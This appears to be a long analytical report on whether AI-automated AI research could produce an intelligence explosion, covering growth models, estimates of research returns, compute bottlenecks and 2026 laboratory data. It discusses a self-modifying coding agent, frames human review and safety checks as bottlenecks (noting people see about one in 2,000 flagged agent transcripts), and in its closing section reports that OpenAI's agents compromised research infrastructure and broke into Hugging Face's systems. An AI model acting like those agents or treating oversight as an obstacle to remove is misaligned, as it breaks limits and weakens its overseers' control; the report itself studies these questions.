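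Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between "intelligence", an individual's mental capacity, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. A person with a map and a phone has more techne than the same person without them, but no more intelligence. In these terms, Chollet claims that an AI could have superhuman intelligence and still need all of civilisation's techne to make progress.

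### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He accepts that a mind needs some experience of the world, but points out that the amount may be small or quick to acquire. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, surpassed the whole human Go tradition in three days. The result refutes the general claim that one system can't outdo what civilisation has learned about a subject. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where trials take longer and are harder to score.

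Yudkowsky also objects to Chollet's argument that if intelligence brought great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could. He replies that all human brains have much the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't mean people can't. He is right that differences between people don't set a limit for machines, though the chimpanzee comparison, like his earlier one with *Australopithecus*, leaves out the role of cumulative culture.

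Yudkowsky cites an online chess game to show that a crowd can be inefficient. In it, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who worked together with advice from four chess masters. One skilled mind can outperform a badly organised crowd, but the game doesn't show what Kasparov could have done without a tradition, because he had learned from books, coaches and the recorded games of earlier masters.

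Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had to share ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, which by Amdahl's law would mean that slightly under 2 per cent of the work didn't speed up at all. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's researchers by a factor of five at most, which would leave about 20 per cent of the work unaffected. Nobody had measured either figure, but Chollet's position would require the first factor to be close to one, which is hard to believe.

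Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about what the history of civilisation shows. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has advanced at a steady pace rather than accelerating, and blames badly run institutions. He also says that a graph of world output disproves Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. He is right about that, but exponential growth is not the same as an intelligence explosion.

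Chollet's best point is that an intelligent machine would need tradition. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine could learn much of that tradition from text and then be copied many times. A million copies that share tools and results would be closer to a civilisation than to a lone genius, if they didn't all try the same thing.

### Machines in Henrich's model

An engineer can copy a trained model perfectly, which makes both a and b zero in Henrich's equation. The change in skill is then also zero, whether there are ten copies or ten billion, so perfect copying prevents loss but doesn't bring any improvement.

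The copies have to try different things to improve. Suppose most attempts turn out worse than the original, with a/b at 8 as in the table. Only about one attempt in 3,000 would then be better. With 800 attempts in each generation, a human population would lose skill, because the old teachers die and their successors are usually slightly worse. A laboratory can keep the old version and discard the failures. If it could tell which attempts were better, it would find an improvement in about 23 per cent of rounds and lose nothing in the others.

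In the model, people need a minimum population to preserve their knowledge, but machines with reliable storage do not. Writing has also made human traditions less dependent on population size, although readers still have to understand what earlier people wrote.

Extra copies bring diminishing returns because N enters the formula through a logarithm. If a is zero, meaning typical attempts are as good as the original, 1,000 different attempts raise skill by 7.5b per round. A million different attempts raise it by 14.4b, less than twice as much. If a million identical copies produce only 100 different attempts, the gain falls to 5.2b. In this model, variety is an essential step and a faster round is a speed multiplier. Replacing a 25-year human generation with a one-week machine generation would make the process 1,300 times faster.

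We can't tell from the model whether growth would be explosive, because it doesn't specify how a machine's research output depends on its skill. If the number of different attempts doubles every round, each round adds slightly more skill than the last. Output will then double faster and faster if every unit of skill doubles it, but its doublings will take longer and longer if it is only proportional to skill. Better machines might also think of more varied experiments, which would increase b, but Henrich treats b as fixed.

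### Language models as carriers of culture

In March 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are best understood as "cultural and social technologies". They compared these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. A language model summarises a vast amount of human text and lets people draw on it by asking questions. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the model as an individual mind that may soon outgrow its makers.

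This description fits pre-training well and agrees with Chollet about where the model's abilities come from. It fits reinforcement learning less well if, as some evidence suggests, such training can add new abilities. Carrying culture also doesn't prevent a system from adding to it. Scientists learn nearly everything they know from other people, and some still make discoveries.

It is less clear whether language models add enough variety. For the 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang of the University of Washington and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver. The models came from several companies, so replacing some copies of one model with another company's model may add less variety than expected. Writing metaphors is very different from designing experiments, but a shared tendency to give familiar answers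 would reduce the effective number of learners in both.

Models also lose information when they pass it on in words, which doesn't happen when engineers copy the underlying files. Jérémy Perez and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a version of the game of telephone, in which each model wrote a new text based on the one it received from the model before. The texts drifted towards certain levels of positivity, difficulty and length. The drift was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as to take inspiration from a story, than when the model only had to rephrase it. A group of AI systems doing research and communicating through written summaries could therefore develop copying errors and habits of its own.

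### Generations of AI agents

A few experiments have tested whether AI systems can accumulate knowledge as people do. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained agents on small simulated tasks, such as remembering a sequence or finding a short route between cities. Each new agent could learn from one of the previous generation, but also had to practise alone. Over several generations, the agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience. Here tradition made learning more efficient, but only because the agents also explored for themselves.

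Also in 2024, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups whose members changed whom they communicated with did better than groups in which everyone shared everything. Derex and Boyd had found much the same with students, which suggests that too much sharing can be a problem in any group, human or not, whose members prefer to build on whatever already works.

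Of these experiments, the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to an intelligence explosion. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI described it in May 2025. It was a programming agent that rewrote its own code, including its tools and the way it organised its work. The researchers tested every new version on programming problems and kept an archive of earlier versions, any of which could be modified to produce the next. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the best version solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

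The researchers also ran two restricted versions. In one, each new agent had to be built from the latest one. Performance improved much less, partly because a change that seemed unhelpful at first sometimes led to a better agent later. In the other, the original agent did all the rewriting. Progress was also slower, which shows that the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

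That is the feedback an explosion needs, but on a small scale. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent is only 1.3 doublings, and the agents all used the same language model, which they could not retrain. They were improving a tradition of tools and working methods but not the mind that used them, much as people have done for most of their history.

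## A growth model of AI research done by AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine became better at improving itself, but that alone does not make growth explosive. Each improvement makes the next researcher more capable but also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Economists who study innovation weigh these two effects with an equation that several researchers have applied to AI systems that do AI research.

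### Yudkowsky's question

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much more intelligent a machine would become if it used its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each adjustment and then settled. When Fermi raised k to 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes.

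The time between rounds also mattered. In Fermi's reactor, k stayed above 1 only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had given the same k, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three possible returns on thinking. In the "fizzle", a huge amount of work brings only a logarithmic gain. A machine that does a million units of work gains about 14 units, and adding those 14 to the million barely changes the next gain. In the "combustion", AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially, so growth speeds up but stays roughly exponential. In the "explosion", returns are much higher. Yudkowsky argued for this case by pointing out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, while an AI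 could.

He favoured the explosion view but treated the size of the returns as an open problem. The reactor is an imperfect analogy for the explosion because its neutrons double at a steady pace for any fixed k above 1, so their growth is only exponential.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do when they run it. If A doubles, the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. Let L be the research effort that goes into improving the software. The standard model gives the growth rate of A as

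g = c × L^m × A^(−b).

The exponent m is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If m is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.3, each doubling of the software makes further progress about 19 per cent slower for the same effort. Anything else that makes research faster or slower by a constant factor goes into c.

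While people do the research, L depends on how many of them the laboratories hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives

g proportional to A^(m − b).

If m is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if m is smaller, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(b − m) times as long as the one before. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive the same ratio. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and m is 0.6.

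| b | m/b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 times as long | 56 months | about 64 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 90 months | about 179 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | equally long | 120 months | none |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.07 times as long | 167 months | none |

In the top two rows, infinitely many doublings occur in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example. This model can accelerate on fixed hardware, unlike Kurzweil's equations, which required growing outside investment.

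It would be hard to tell early on which row describes the world. The first three doublings take 34 months if b is 0.5 and 39 months if b is 0.7, although growth is explosive only when b is 0.5.

### What removing a burden changes

Suppose an inherited trait wastes a fifth of every AI researcher's effort. Removing it multiplies L by 1.25 at every level of software. Since L has an exponent of 0.6, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.25^0.6, or about 1.14. The first doubling then takes 10.5 months, and each later doubling is faster by the same factor than it would be with the trait.

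Removing a burden of this kind has the same effect as raising c. It doesn't change m or b, so each doubling still takes 0.81 times as long as the last if b is 0.3, and 1.07 times as long if b is 0.7. When b is 0.3, the explosive series of doublings ends after 56 months instead of 64. When b is 0.7, growth still slows, and the doubling time is back to 12 months after about two doublings. Removing the burden therefore cannot turn steady growth into an explosion.

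Davidson and Houlden's simulations behave in the same way. They imagine that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times faster. In a simple version of their model, the extra researchers speed up software progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. After considering other methods, they settle on a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Doubling this initial speed-up would make the whole curve run twice as fast, including its peak.

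A large multiplier could still transform the world. If b is 0.7, growth never accelerates, but an eightfold speed-up would cut the time for the ten doublings in the table from 167 months to 21. Software would improve a thousandfold in under two years, which easily fits Chan and colleagues' looser definition of an intelligence explosion.

A trait could also change the exponents. If AI researchers have all learned the same habits from the same text, they may try the same experiments, so adding researchers would help little and m would be lower. Suppose b is 0.5 and greater variety raises m from 0.4 to 0.6. Then m/b rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and growth that would have slowed becomes explosive. Jiang and colleagues collected similar metaphors from 25 language models, so it is worth testing whether research by AI shows the same lack of variety, but nobody has measured the effect on m. Discarding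 the tradition could make duplication worse, because a researcher who knew nothing of it would repeat other people's failures.

In one passage, Davidson and Houlden treat culture as something like a burden. They estimate how much better machine learning could become than human learning, and note that a human expert on AI spends at most eight hours a day in focused study and has also spent time on poetry and history. They count skipping irrelevant learning as a gain of at least three- to tenfold. This is one of many gains that determine how far software can improve, so in their model it gives growth more room to continue.

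### When people remain essential

An essential human step limits L itself. Suppose that some research tasks need people, and that AI can therefore raise total research effort to at most ten times its starting level. Let m be 0.6 and b be 0.3, the most explosive case in the table. Growth accelerates at first, and by the time the software has improved tenfold, it is growing twice as fast as it did at the start. But L can't rise any further, so from then on

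g = c × (10L₀)^m × A^(−b),

where L₀ is the starting effort. Only A can now change, and as it rises the growth rate falls. The software is back to its original growth rate after a hundredfold improvement, and grows half as fast after a thousandfold one. Unlike in the earlier example of a six-month review, growth here falls below exponential, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort can't grow to compensate.

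This conclusion depends on whether the human share of the work shrinks. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the standard equation lets quantity replace quality, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

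An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress stalls on the tasks that people still have to do, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people do half the work now, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two. This pace of automation is well above what an explosion requires in his central estimate.

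But people may keep a task for reasons unrelated to its length. A manager's approval might take only ten minutes but still require a manager because of company policy or the law. A model that can work alone for a month would not remove that step. Davidson and Houlden exclude such steps by assuming that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks. Human caution and custom would slow research through those pauses, so the forecasts apply only if people skip them.

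### Estimates of the returns

The ratio m/b, usually written r, measures the returns to research. Researchers can estimate it without knowing m or b separately. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then L^m × A^(−b) must have stayed constant. This requires

m × growth rate of L = b × growth rate of A,

so r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles in a year and software doubles 1.2 times, r is 1.2.

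Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use world population to show what r above 1 looks like. The population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas about how to grow food, and the extra food supported more people. For AI software, they think r is around 1 or slightly higher. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent.

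Several groups have estimated r from the history of software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects most of the estimates below and adds the one for efficiency.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency, from several sources | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
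| Computer vision, without those adjustments | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence does not settle whether growth would speed up or slow down. Some of the central values agree closely, but they depend on a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden based their adjusted figure for computer vision on an initial estimate of 1.4. They doubled this because more efficient training also lets developers build more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They then reduced it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over the research. Several of these adjustments are large enough to move the result across 1 if they are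 wrong.

Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli's comparison gives the paper's range for r as 1 to 4, based on the growth of software relative to research inputs. Davidson and colleagues give it as 0.5 to 2, after allowing for scarce experiments. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, so this allowance makes acceleration uncertain where it had been almost guaranteed.

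Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both of his conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how he chose the ranges and because the data describe research done mainly by people. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Better measurements of how quickly efficiency improves would remove about 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than better measurements of all the other inputs together. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

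### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Part of AI research is running experiments on expensive computers. If AI supplies unlimited thinking but the number of computers stays the same, progress depends on how well careful thought can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion in terms of σ, which here measures how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power.

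| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | m greater than b |
| Exactly 1 | m × labour's share of research greater than b |
| Below 1 | b below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

With an m of 0.6, a b of 0.5 and a labour share of one half, growth is explosive if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, m times labour's share is 0.3, which is less than b, so growth slows. If σ is below 1, computing power is an essential step and limits research effort just as the human tasks did. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. Their central guesses are the same m and labour share but a b of 0.25, so their r is 0.3 divided by 0.25, or 1.2.

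Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing, and the laboratories used much more computing power per employee. The size of this shift implied a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if m is greater than b.

However, the laboratories' models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking can't replace large experiments at all.

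Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on 27 yearly observations in total, and Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, in effect assuming that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also describe the result as qualitatively similar when they calculated the price of computing differently, but the estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89.

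The two estimates differ on whether small experiments are enough. If a test on a small model predicts results in one a thousand times larger, AI researchers can learn a lot on fixed hardware by planning many small tests. If some ideas work only at full size, the researchers have to wait for the computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that computing power for training new models could also run short.

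### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Extending a trend can be misleading. In a famous model from 1960, world population grew faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

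Davidson and colleagues use the same history to illustrate acceleration. Both uses are fair, because population growth accelerated for centuries and then slowed. Davidson and Houlden build a slowdown into their model by letting r fall as software approaches its limits. In their median case, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits. They still estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These forecasts need much weaker evidence than the claim of unlimited growth that Thorstad criticises.

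Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with AI would not remove it.

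The growth equation already includes this difficulty as b. The chip figures support the possibility of acceleration. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, while an 18-fold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still led to about five doublings of the product. If research effort had grown in step with the chips, progress would have accelerated. Davidson and colleagues also get about 5 for computing power per dollar, and about 3 when they count only the contribution of human thought. Software has a much lower r, so Thorstad's objection is stronger there.

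Thorstad also argues that advocates of an explosion extrapolate from too little evidence. Chalmers had compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person to defend the idea that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that such returns last. Estimates of r rest on much more data, but those data also come from the past, and an explosion would take software far beyond the levels they cover.

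Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around two bottlenecks, the months needed to train a new model and the cost of experiments. For instance, a laboratory could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulations, their main results changed by no more than two percentage points. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that fixed lags of a few years before research pays off would delay rapid progress but not prevent it. That argument works for a one-time delay, but a required human approval would recur in every round.

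Thorstad points out that physical limits will also slow progress. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Forethought replies that the limits are a long way off. It estimates that better software could raise the effective computing power available to AI by about 13 orders of magnitude, and better chip technology by about six more. No historical trend has come close to testing these figures, and Davidson and Houlden call their own estimate of the software limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

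Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits increased 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in performance.

How serious this is depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. A chess player who gains 400 Elo points improves the odds of beating the same opponent tenfold, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The growth model avoids measuring intelligence by counting how much research the software can do, but its users still have to decide how much more research a more capable model can do. Davidson and Houlden doubled their estimate of r to allow for better models, based on small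 machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the same adjustments give an r of about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

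## AI research in the laboratories in 2026

The estimates of r come from years in which people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code and carrying out research tasks at OpenAI that would take a skilled person days. Both companies had begun to publish figures on this work, which give some idea of what has sped up and what still runs at human speed. Some steps may stay slow because of people's feelings and customs, but there are also more ordinary reasons, such as how fast a person can read.

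### What the laboratories report

The companies measured their own work, and outsiders can't fully check the results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

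Claude was also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If a better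 step gains as much as a worse one loses, replacing the researcher with the model would help only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's choices were detours.

In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5. The index doesn't measure speed, so it could rise even if research went no faster.

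OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Some researchers ran four or more agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

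The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### How much faster research has become

Asking the staff is the easiest way to estimate the speed-up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge these effects.

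A controlled trial would be better, but METR had trouble running one. It reported in February 2026 that more and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do any of the tasks without AI. Those who declined were probably the developers AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the effect. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

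Other evidence pointed to a more modest effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document from September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be especially strict when judging work on their own subject.

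The best outside evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

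METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is higher than the minimum in the system card but less than a doubling.

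The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, mentions METR's warnings that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to their models.

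Some of the recent acceleration in AI had causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. METR likewise thinks other factors contributed more than AI assistance to the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025.

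Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If the company was moving only about twice as fast, either the staff were overestimating or their own speed no longer determined the company's. Both are probably partly true.

### Review and release

A software company shows more clearly what happens when one step speeds up and the next does not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

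The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The figures in the first column below date from before then or soon after.

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole firm. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. This figure is still uncertain because developers could choose when to start.

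Total pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because the firm had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. So each reviewer did about as much careful reading as before. The firm worked around this limit by reducing the amount of careful reading it required and having AI do more of it.

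Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes as a result, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. A firm that skips review might not discover the problems for years.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further along the process, at finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce such a gap. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes 2.8 times faster while everything else stays the same, then

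1/((1 − p) + p/2.8) = 1.3,

which gives a p of about 0.36. The result is as if coding were 36 per cent of the work. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent.

This is only an illustration, because Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long each stage took. More coding activity doesn't mean each piece of code took less time. Developers may have used AI to write experimental programs they never meant to release, or put more into each release. The 180 per cent is also the top of a range, and a smaller increase in coding would imply a larger p. An AI laboratory also differs from a software firm because its researchers can learn from code they never release.

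### What still runs at human speed

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence for this conclusion. Anthropic itself, however, wrote in June that human code review had already become a bottleneck, and that its staff had far more new ideas and tools than they could pursue.

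Human attention is one limit on how fast machine intelligence can grow. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were working on Anthropic's main internal platform, and automated systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for a closer look. People saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The rest went to other automated checks. Reading all the flagged transcripts, at half an hour each, would take 1,250 people working 40 hours a week.

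The slowness of human thought explains that number, not emotion or tradition. A reviewer with no fear of mistakes and no attachment to old ways of coding would still need time to read. Kurzweil did include slow thinking among people's handicaps.

According to Anthropic, people are still better than the models at judging which problems are important, whether to believe a result and when to abandon an approach. The patient EVR had trouble with something like the last of these in his daily life. If feelings help researchers notice that a project is failing, emotion is part of why the laboratories still need people, and removing it would make research worse. Nobody has tested this on AI researchers. Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which need less of this judgement than rare new ideas do.

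Rules and habits are closest to what Bishop meant by tradition. A rule that a person must approve each change can hold up an agent for hours, but people can drop it quickly, as the software firm did for about a fifth of its changes. Inherited code was a more persistent limit. When developers at the firm started using AI, their output rose by 44 per cent in collections of code begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Habits can also favour machines, and METR found that developers refused to go back to working without AI.

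One limit on AI research, computing power, has nothing to do with human traits. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August 2026, but some of the increase may have come from the company having much more computing power than in 2025. Anthropic similarly says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses computing power.

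Experiments also take time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. A training run of several weeks sets a minimum time for each generation. Ord showed that this minimum limits growth only if each generation brings too small an improvement.

Experiments are harder in other sciences than in AI research, because most of the data in AI research come from computers. Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions in which scientists used Claude, according to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Collecting data takes up 28.6 per cent of researchers' working time but accounted for only 11.5 per cent of sessions in Claude's chat and office tools. So far, scientists use Claude mostly to analyse data and write, not to get round slow experiments as Loosemore and Goertzel hoped.

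### The training pauses

People can also slow research on purpose. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service where its models trained after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents with its agents, as the Associated Press reported.

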